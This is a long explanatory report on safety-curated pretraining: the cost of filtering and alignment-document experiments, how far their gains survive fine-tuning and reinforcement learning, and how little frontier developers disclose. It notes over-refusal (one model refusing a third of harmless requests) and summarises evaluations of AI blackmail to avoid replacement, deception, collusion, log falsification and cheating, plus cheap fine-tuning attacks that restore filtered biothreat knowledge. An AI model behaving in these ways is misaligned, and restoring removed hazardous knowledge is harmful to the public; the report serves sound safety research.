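Branching saves the most when the documents are added late in training. Tice and colleagues tried adding documents only in midtraining, which is the last 9% of base training, and, separately, only in a further billion tokens after that. They call this last stage the final 1% of training, though a billion tokens is closer to 0.2%. One pair of full runs costs $118,000. For the same money, a developer could try about 20 midtraining mixes, including fine-tuning for each, or more than 200 versions of the billion-token stage.

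At that point, post-training takes more compute than the insertion. Fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens takes roughly four times as much compute as continued training on 1 billion. The gap is likely to be greater for models that go through long reinforcement learning, because each arm still needs its own post-training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed this pattern. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) from the set about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues had released. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and gave a third copy neither set. Each copy then went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning.

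The three models didn't differ significantly on a test of graduate-level science or a set of competitive programming problems. This is useful evidence on capability from a much stronger model than those of Tice and colleagues, but OpenAI gives no scores or margins of error, and only a small amount of text was added. The added text also had a weak effect on behaviour outside questions close to the training documents.

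OpenAI chose midtraining because midtraining changes are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". Derisking a change means testing it until the developer is confident that it won't damage the final model. The developer can test a midtraining change on the model it is about to release instead of extrapolating from smaller models. If the change fails, the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved before midtraining and loses only that stage. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of ruining the stage it affects. The expected loss is then $2 million for a $100 million pretraining run and $200,000 for a $10 million midtraining stage.

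Geodesic Research, the British non-profit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, reports similar advice from frontier developers, who told it that midtraining changes are easier to integrate. The two statements aren't fully independent, because Tomek Korbak, the first author of OpenAI's post, also advises Geodesic. Still, both come from people in a position to know how developers make such decisions, and the reasoning is consistent with the costs.

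Testing a change only late in training saves compute but limits what the test can show. A filter meant to keep a model ignorant of biological weapons can't be tested fairly this way, because the model has already read the text. Late results may also poorly predict the effect of adding the same documents earlier. In Tice and colleagues' base models, documents added near the end of training changed behaviour more than documents spread throughout, even though there were only a tenth as many late documents. The ranking was less clear after post-training. OpenAI itself says the effects of earlier changes might last better through reinforcement learning.

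Late training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the content of the new documents. O'Brien notes that safety researchers often fail to mix in text the model has already seen, and then find that the model becomes incoherent or forgets things. Tice and colleagues did mix in such text, but a developer who doesn't may blame the safety text for damage that the training procedure caused.

### Borrowing models that others have trained

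The cheapest way to get a baseline is to reuse a model that someone else has trained. For theirs, Tice and colleagues used the *Deep Ignorance* model from the end of pretraining and ran only the midtraining themselves, which saved about 18,000 H100-hours, or $54,000. They have also released their own models and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, so OpenAI could run its test without generating any documents.

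A borrowed baseline is a good match only if everything except the training text is the same. Differences in software, hardware or data order get mixed into the measured effect of the change, and the borrower would have to pay to rerun the baseline with another seed. Released models are also useful only for studying the kinds of changes their makers chose to test. Models trained on data filtered for biology can show a great deal about filtering biology, but they can't show how much a cybersecurity filter would reduce capability or how much compute it would need.

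Starting from a large open-weight model allows more realistic tests. Geodesic now mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that activates 12 billion parameters at a time and that Geodesic considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. According to O'Brien, the versions Geodesic trained on added documents used the new information and kept the capabilities of the version trained without them. Few outside groups could afford to pretrain such a model even once. Not all open models are suitable, because some developers release only the post-trained version. If the original training text is secret, researchers can only approximate the text they should mix back in.

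### What frontier developers spend on experiments

A frontier developer can't realistically repeat a full-size training run just to test a filter. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That is 86 million to 396 million H100-hours, at least 4,000 times as much as one run by Tice and colleagues.

AI developers routinely run experiments smaller than their final training runs. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese companies, so the pattern isn't limited to the largest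 developers.

The percentages are rough. The OpenAI figure relies on investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year, and MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models. The percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. But even if the true shares were twice as high, most of the spending would still go to other work.

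OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. The twelve-run experiment, at $708,000, would have been less than 0.02% of the remaining $4.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives a projected figure of about $9 billion for 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and development. The twelve runs together would use as much compute as half of those chips provide in about 17 minutes.

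A frontier developer can therefore easily afford to repeat runs with different random seeds at this size. It is harder to decide whether to pay for tests closer to the size of its own models, where a set of runs costs tens of millions of dollars and uses chips that could otherwise run experiments meant to improve the model. The developer could reduce this cost by making the filtered corpus the default for all data experiments. It would run most of those experiments anyway, so only the unfiltered comparison would be extra.

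A mistake also costs more when the final run is larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that frontier developers may prefer recipes they have already tried, because a failure costs them so much more. That would make them less likely to adopt any unfamiliar change to pretraining text, including one that looks harmless in small models.

### Who else can pay for pretraining runs

Outside the large companies, these experiments depend heavily on donated or public computing. Tice and colleagues trained their models on Isambard, a British public supercomputer with about 5,000 GH200s, chips that pair an H100-class GPU with a CPU. In a funding request, Geodesic Research listed about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the UK AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, that would pay for eight full runs, or four arms with two seeds each, if nothing went wrong.

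Geodesic described staffing, not compute, as its bottleneck, and asked for $450,000 to cover six months of salaries. For a group without donated compute, compute would be the larger problem, because the twelve-run experiment costs more than those salaries. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, has offered researchers free use of 256 A100s, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so a single 6.9-billion-parameter run would occupy the whole cluster for about ten days, and twelve runs would take four months. Because many projects share the cluster, it is better suited to ladders of small models and late insertion.

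Even Geodesic is now moving away from full pretraining runs, because midtraining worked well enough in its earlier experiments and lets it use larger models. If other outside groups do the same, they will produce more evidence about added text than about filtering, because testing filtering requires training a model from scratch. New measurements of how filtering affects capability and compute would then have to come mainly from the companies that can afford full pretraining runs.

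## Checking how much of the safety gain survives later training

Whether safety-curated pretraining is worth the lost capability and extra compute depends on how much of the added safety survives later training. Every commercial model goes through post-training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Filtering out technical knowledge has held up best. The knowledge comes back mainly when someone trains the model on the kind of text that was removed, although the computing for that can cost less than $100. Improvements in behaviour outlasted ordinary fine-tuning in small models, but mostly disappeared when OpenAI trained a more capable model to reason.

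### Retraining a filtered model on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject, in about 10,000 steps (parameter updates). For comparison, they did the same to unfiltered models protected with circuit breaking, a post-training method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as existing post-training safeguards.

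The two methods also differed when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text. After training on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' biothreat scores didn't change. Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents, so a safeguard that fails this test can fail without any attacker. Circuit breaking probably hides knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model has little of that knowledge for fine-tuning to restore.

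Filtering did worse against one attack that directly altered the model's internal activity. The attack raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on a version of the test without listed answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it mostly made the model better at guessing. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best protection overall. Adding documents with deliberately false biology during midtraining did not help, and it raised the filtered models' scores on several tests.

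Rathi and Radford instead measured durability by counting how many tokens of medical text it took to bring a filtered model's loss on medicine down to that of an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with unlearning, which here meant retraining a finished model so that its internal activity on medical text became close to random. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning. Loss masking took 3 times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times.

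The last figure seems to conflict with the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found, since they also filtered whole documents. But the studies used different post-training methods and measures, and their filters differed in thoroughness. Rathi and Radford's document filter left a good deal of medical text in the corpus, so the model had less to relearn. A developer therefore can't assume every filter will be ten times as durable as a post-training safeguard.

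### The price of undoing a filter

By the standard formula, fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.06% of the compute needed to train it on 550 billion tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume the attacker already has suitable text and that 10,000 steps are enough. O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant up to 10,000 steps, so full recovery might cost somewhat more.

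Maiwald and colleagues directly measured the cost of undoing data filtering in protein models. They retrained filtered models on viral proteins until the models performed as well as unfiltered ones. The most expensive to retrain, a 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. At least in the 650-million-parameter model, retraining also raised loss on non-viral proteins by more than the filter had.

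Even permitted data restored some of the lost ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also improved its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the filtered model remained behind.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens to recover, because filtering had left them further behind. Rathi and Radford found that they needed less retraining as a share of pretraining compute. Both findings could be right, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. The compute needed in either case wouldn't deter anyone able to fine-tune a model.

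An attacker may find suitable text harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests, which supplied the text for O'Brien and colleagues' attack, cost more than $200,000 to make, according to their paper. They expect an attacker would need experts and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars to assemble something comparable. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are in public databases. Text filtered out of a public web crawl also stays public, so filtering protects most when the dangerous material is scarce and takes an expert to recognise.

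### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use harmful information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. However, no defence worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

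They point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so a model that only repeats the paper adds little danger. This argument is weaker for a model that can explain a paper its user couldn't follow, or combine several papers. For models that run only on the developer's servers, a filtered model's ability to use documents it is given can even be useful. The developer could offer everyone the same filtered model but give only vetted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

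### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Refusing harmful requests is a propensity, and it wears off more easily. Maini and colleagues tested SafeLM at three points: after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some refusals, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. These are the attack success rates:

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with the search that avoids the tag |
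|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, the model with ordinary pretraining complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests, so curated pretraining could lower that rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. Later training on harmless mathematics data undid nearly all of that model's safety training, while the models with safety pretraining lost less of theirs.

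The team then added the changes to the pretraining data one at a time and repeated the test after the mathematics:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rephrased harmful pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral lessons | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| Plus tags and the search | 8.4% | −14.6 |

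The first and last rates come from the conference version of Maini and colleagues' paper. The rate for the model with moral lessons is 20.0% in the text of the paper's first version but 23.0% in two of its charts. Maini and colleagues also write that moral lessons produced the largest gain, which is wrong with either figure because the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by more.

The largest reduction came from combining tags with the search, which multiplies the compute for every reply. A developer who uses the rewritten text without the search should expect an attack success rate closer to 23% than to 8%. Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only during instruction tuning, and the attack success rate was about 30% after the training on mathematics. That model apparently had ordinary pretraining, so its higher rate may reflect the lack of safety text as well as the later introduction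 of the tag.

A later comparison suggests that SafeLM's safety comes partly from refusing too much. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of the paper's own small models. SafeLM's base model, when post-trained on the paper's data instead, refused only 17.3% of harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones.

They also found that mixing safety examples into later training data protects refusals. When they fine-tuned several models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Models that had seen safety text throughout pretraining had no clear advantage. With 3,000 safety examples mixed into the chemistry data, the rate was about 2% for every model, including the one with ordinary pretraining. A developer who controls all later training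 can therefore protect refusals without changing the pretraining text, but the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on users to include the safety examples.

### Why removing toxic text can backfire

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% with only the safest pages is weak evidence on its own, because the paper doesn't show how much the rate varies between training runs. But O'Brien and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested two instruction-tuned models from the SafeLM project, one with ordinary pretraining and one pretrained on text filtered for toxicity and harm. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and its variants with extra defences were not consistently more robust than the unfiltered ones. The filtered model was also much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of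 compliance. Circuit breaking, which had quickly failed as a safeguard for biology knowledge, was effective here.

This is consistent with the 8.4% result. O'Brien and colleagues don't report testing the tags or the search, and their fine-tuning was hostile, whereas the fine-tuning on mathematics was harmless. Both sets of results suggest that removing harmful text does little to make a model refuse harmful requests.

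Li and colleagues came to a similar view in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which also used small models. As Rathi and Radford describe the work, reducing the amount of toxic text in pretraining makes models worse at recognising it, which makes it harder to train them to refuse.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering out knowledge is different from filtering out insults. A model that has never learned medicine can refuse medical questions because they look unfamiliar, but insults consist mostly of familiar words, so they are much harder to recognize this way. In support, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filters out two subjects may therefore find it hard to train the model to refuse questions about only one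 of them.

### Good behaviour after ordinary post-training

Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining, which cut the base model's share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. On the textbook scenarios, which the documents didn't cover, the share fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the two rates less, to 31% and 22%.

All the models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model made the harmful choice 34% of the time and the model with added documents 9%. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 points to 25. The timing of the documents made little difference by this stage. In a comparison of schedules, where harmful choices were somewhat more common overall, the rate was 13.2% with documents throughout training and 15.2% with documents added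 after midtraining.

But the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as dangerous requests and toxic language, while the tests covered deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. A developer who trained directly against deception might improve the baseline and narrow the gap further.

Documents about badly behaved AI raised the base model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model unexpectedly behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for toxic text, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that documents about good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave more widely.

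### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI used documents from the same collection in a more capable model, with later training closer to what commercial models go through. The experiment differs from the original in almost every respect:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when added late | 340 million tokens |
| Stage | Throughout training, in midtraining, or after it | After pretraining, with no other text mixed in |
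| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Later training | Fine-tuning and preference training, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety examples |
| Tests | Two-choice scenarios | The same scenarios, seven chat tests and two groups of agent tests |

On the two-choice scenarios, as expected, the model given documents about good behaviour did best, the one given neither kind came next, and the one given documents about bad behaviour did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. All three models behaved much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones, which left less room for improvement.

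The seven chat tests included tests of deception in real conversations, compliance with OpenAI's specification for model behaviour, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On five of them, the model given good examples and the model given bad examples scored about the same. The model given good examples did better on the blackmail test, and the one given bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model with no added documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment may help whether or not the AI in them behaves well.

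In the agent tests, models could break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks. The three models' average scores on these tests didn't differ significantly. The model given good examples did best on the tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents. Continued reinforcement learning affected both chat and agent results more than the documents did, even though it contained no safety training. The documents had little lasting benefit, but they didn't appear to reduce capability much either, since the three models were equally capable.

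This is a serious negative result for the method as Tice and colleagues designed it, but it doesn't rule out other versions. The experiments differ in too many ways to single out the reasoning training as the cause. There may also have been too little text for a model of this size. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and normal safety training might have strengthened that effect or made it redundant.

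### When later training pulls the other way

Later experiments varied some of these conditions separately. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a model assigns trading crews to routes in an invented world, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the charter, mixed with ordinary text, and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice. When the methods led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

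They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recall the rules, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. The effect also occurred in reverse, but was weaker. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

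Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points after fine-tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. The model could still reproduce the rule but no longer acted on it, which fits the distinction between knowledge and propensity.

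The charter documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. They raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. This is a concern because developers want the added text to cover situations they can't demonstrate in post-training.

The setting is artificial, and most results come from a single run. The conflicting examples were also about the exact choice being tested, which makes them unusually effective at overriding the documents. But commercial post-training uses far more data, and a developer can't easily check that none of it rewards behaviour that conflicts with the earlier documents.

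The review of related work in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* includes more favourable findings. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, found that training on documents about the company's constitution for its models improved behaviour on new agent tests, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), by Cho and colleagues, reported positive results in several settings, but weaker ones when the model came under pressure or faced a conflict after fine-tuning. Both papers used documents based on principles, whereas OpenAI used stories about AI systems making choices. That might explain why their results were more favourable, but the models and the later training also differed.

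### Whether earlier text lasts longer

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* has the most direct test of when to add safety data. The researchers had a language model write short first-person reflections, based on a set of principles, and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, and another was trained on the same reflections only at the end. Two more models were pretrained without them, one on ordinary data and one on filtered data. All four models then received the same fine-tuning.

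On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training text, the model trained on reflections from the beginning chose the risky option 18 points less often than the model with ordinary pretraining. Neither late reflections nor filtering produced such an improvement. For resisting harmful requests, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. On the dilemmas, early reflections outperformed late ones by about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and by 19 points in the larger model. Tests on small models may therefore underestimate the benefit, although two sizes with one run each are weak evidence for a trend.

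The gain on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning with answers that the same kind of model had written using the same principles. With ordinary answers to the same questions, most of the advantage disappeared. Raising the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning from 0% to 60% made little difference to the dilemma results. A developer who adds the early reflections to pretraining without the matching fine-tuning may therefore get much less from them.

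After the further training on chemistry, all the models did worse on the dilemmas, but those with early reflections kept their lead. This gives some support to OpenAI's suggestion that earlier changes might last better, but it doesn't test reinforcement learning, on which some developers now spend about as much compute as on pretraining. None of these experiments adds safety text from the start of pretraining and then trains the model to reason with reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether starting early would have prevented the loss that OpenAI found.

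## Reading what frontier developers disclose about their pretraining data

Frontier developers could answer many of these questions from their own training runs, but they publish little about how they curate pretraining text. OpenAI and Anthropic both write that they filter it, but the data sections of their September 2026 system cards (the safety reports that accompany a new model) don't give the share of text removed, the accuracy of the classifiers or the effect on capability.

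### What the documents contain

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed documents in which Google (for its Gemma models), Meta (for Llama), OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned filtering pretraining text for harmful content. None of the documents gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result.

OpenAI has disclosed the most about gpt-oss, its open-weight model from August 2025. According to the model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. A second OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), examines how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm. It reports that OpenAI also cut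 the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half.

The card for GPT-5, a closed model from the same month, mentions OpenAI's Moderation API (a service that detects harmful text) and a set of safety classifiers. The card's only example of excluded content is sexual material involving minors. A year later, the data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information.

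OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which it published to comply with EU law, is dated one day before the card and describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The card's shorter wording therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI stopped filtering for safety.

At the front of the system card, OpenAI also attributes part of Astra's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. If OpenAI changed that composition to make the model safer, then one of the most capable models on the market had safety-curated pretraining. But the statement doesn't specify whether OpenAI removed text, added documents like those of Tice and colleagues, or did something else. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also changed the reinforcement learning,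 so that figure doesn't show how much the pretraining data contributed. The EU summary adds only that OpenAI generated synthetic data for several purposes, including safety, without giving the amount or the training stage.

Anthropic is briefer still in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. The section on training data and process takes up less than one of the card's more than 200 pages. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of data and lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods. Classification could refer to harm, quality or language. Anthropic's researchers published a much fuller account of a filtering experiment in 2025, but the company doesn't say in this section whether Claude's training text went through a similar filter.

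The table compares what these documents disclose about filtering with what two research projects published:

| Model | Safety filtering stated | Topic | Share removed | Classifier quality | Ablation | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Yes | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | Several biology datasets cut by about half; no figure for the filter | Not given | No, only a comparison with another model | Not measured |
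| GPT-5 | Yes | Harmful or sensitive content | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, in the EU summary | Illegal content; otherwise only "safety" | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Only "classification" | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes | CBRN weapons | Not given | Six methods compared | Yes | No significant drop |
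| *Deep Ignorance* | Yes | Biothreats | 8.42% of pretraining documents with the blocklist alone | Published | Yes | Up to about 1.7 points on MMLU |

The two research rows describe models that nobody sells. The last four columns are almost empty for the four commercial releases, so the finding of O'Brien and colleagues still describes those releases well.

### What OpenAI's comparison can show

Among the released models in the table, only gpt-oss comes with a test of whether the curation worked. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which scores similarly on general science and mathematics tests but for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology text in the same way. They gave both models the same training against refusals, so that refusals would not distort the biology scores. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did about as well. They conclude that the reduction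 had no substantial effect and that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This is weaker evidence against filtering than Casper and colleagues imply when they cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. Wallace and colleagues describe one difference between the two models, the halving of the biology datasets. The CBRN filter is a separate step that dates from GPT-4o, so it may have been applied to o4-mini's data too, in which case the comparison doesn't test the filter.

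Halving a dataset is also a poor way to remove knowledge. If ten documents state the same fact and a developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024. If the developer cuts the data by repeating the dataset fewer times, every document may still be there. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* are instead meant to remove every document on the subject.

The two models may also be less alike than their scores suggest. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, an online discussion from the time of the release, one commenter wrote that gpt-oss scored below o4-mini in outside tests on less familiar benchmarks. The original poster noted that a good virology filter should have greatly lowered the model's score on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and that this doesn't seem to have happened. The poster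 guessed that the filtering did very little, but gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect. If OpenAI had published the share of virology text it removed, there would have been much less uncertainty about the effect.

The comparison can't show whether the curation reduced gpt-oss's general capability either. It starts from the two models' similar general scores, and the models differ in much more than their biology text, so an unfiltered gpt-oss might have scored higher, lower or the same.

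### What the transparency index measures

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities publish a yearly index of how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about, and an outsider needs information on both to work out the cost of a filter. Some companies have stopped disclosing figures they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOPs) but not in 2025.

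The average fell partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But most companies already in the index also scored lower, including OpenAI (down 14 points), Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

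DeepSeek and Alibaba score poorly even though they release their models' weights. Anyone can download such a model and test it on virology, but a low virology score could come from a filter, from a corpus that never had much virology in it, or from a model that is weak at biology in general. The weights alone don't show which explanation is right, or how the same model would have performed if trained on the missing text.

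A reader would learn little about a company's safety filtering even from a high score on the index. Only three of the 100 indicators concern data processing, and they cover its methods, purpose and techniques. Going by that description, a company could satisfy all three without disclosing what share of text it removed or how the filtering affected capability.

### Why developers disclose so little

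OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in these sections why they leave out the figures. Outsiders have suggested most of the possible reasons, and the cases where a developer did publish figures give some idea of how plausible each reason is.

Trade secrecy comes closest to a reason a developer has given, since Anthropic calls its data mix proprietary. The mix of sources, and the way a developer rewrites or supplements them, can make one model better than another, so companies have an obvious motive to hide them. They have much less reason to hide a filter that removes weapons text. A rival gains nothing commercially from learning that the filter removed 2% of documents, and Anthropic has published a comparison of six ways to detect such text. In the online discussion of gpt-oss, a participant who had been studying data filtering expected that a company could share far more "without divulging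 trade secrets". IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM has less to lose than a company with a leading model. Secrecy is easier to justify for OpenAI's changes to Astra's data, because a change in composition may affect capability as well as safety.

Copyright suits may explain some of the vagueness about sources. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* argues that suits by authors, artists and *The New York Times* give companies a reason to leave less of a paper trail, since a vague disclosure is easier to defend than a specific one. This is the outlet's inference, not a company's statement, but the sums involved make it plausible. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. However, disclosing the share of biology text that a developer removed wouldn't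 reveal whose books it used. Legal risk can also encourage detail when the detail makes the company look careful. OpenAI's most specific account of filtering in the EU summary is about copyright. It used the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude.

A third possible reason is security, because an account of what is missing might tell an attacker what to put back. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filters had removed for this reason, but they released their models and code and described the filters in detail. Summary figures give an attacker almost no help, since anyone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of viruses already knows to look for text about viruses. A working classifier is riskier to release, because someone could run it over the public web to collect the pages a developer wanted to remove.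 Developers therefore have a reason to share a classifier only with each other, but not to hide its accuracy.

Security concerns also don't explain why OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss than about GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. Attackers can freely retrain an open-weight model, so these concerns should have made OpenAI most secretive about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues considered a similar risk when they described how to retrain gpt-oss for harm, and decided that a high-level account was safe enough to publish.

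Some developers may have no clean result to report because they filter all their text by default and never train an unfiltered version of the same model. The makeshift comparison with o4-mini fits this explanation. Publishing it also brought OpenAI little credit, because outsiders took it as a sign that the filter had failed, and this may have discouraged other companies from publishing similar comparisons. But a missing ablation can't explain the other gaps in disclosure. A developer can count the removed text as soon as the filter has run, and it has to measure the classifier's accuracy to choose a threshold. It can also run the ablation on a smaller model, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic.

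It is also possible that some filters are light and developers would rather not draw attention to this. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, and Anthropic relaxes some biology safeguards on Mythos for vetted life scientists. A thorough filter would remove the biology knowledge for those customers too. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to rely on safeguards it can switch off for some users, but this isn't evidence about what it filters.

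Weak incentives fit the overall pattern best. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. They scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ended up in the middle. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better, averaging about five times as many points as the rest on the indicators for data, compute and other inputs. Business customers probably ask more questions before they buy, though the index doesn't measure whether they do. Few customers are likely to ask how much virology a developer removed, so the pressure to disclose it would have to come from the law.

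### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little the form asks about safety. For the amount of text, the developer ticks one of three boxes, the largest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Most of the form concerns where the data came from. The part on processing has three sections:

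- **Copyright.** The developer describes how it respects the wishes of rights holders who don't want their work used for training.
- **Illegal content.** The developer gives a general description of how it removes such content. OpenAI answers that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.
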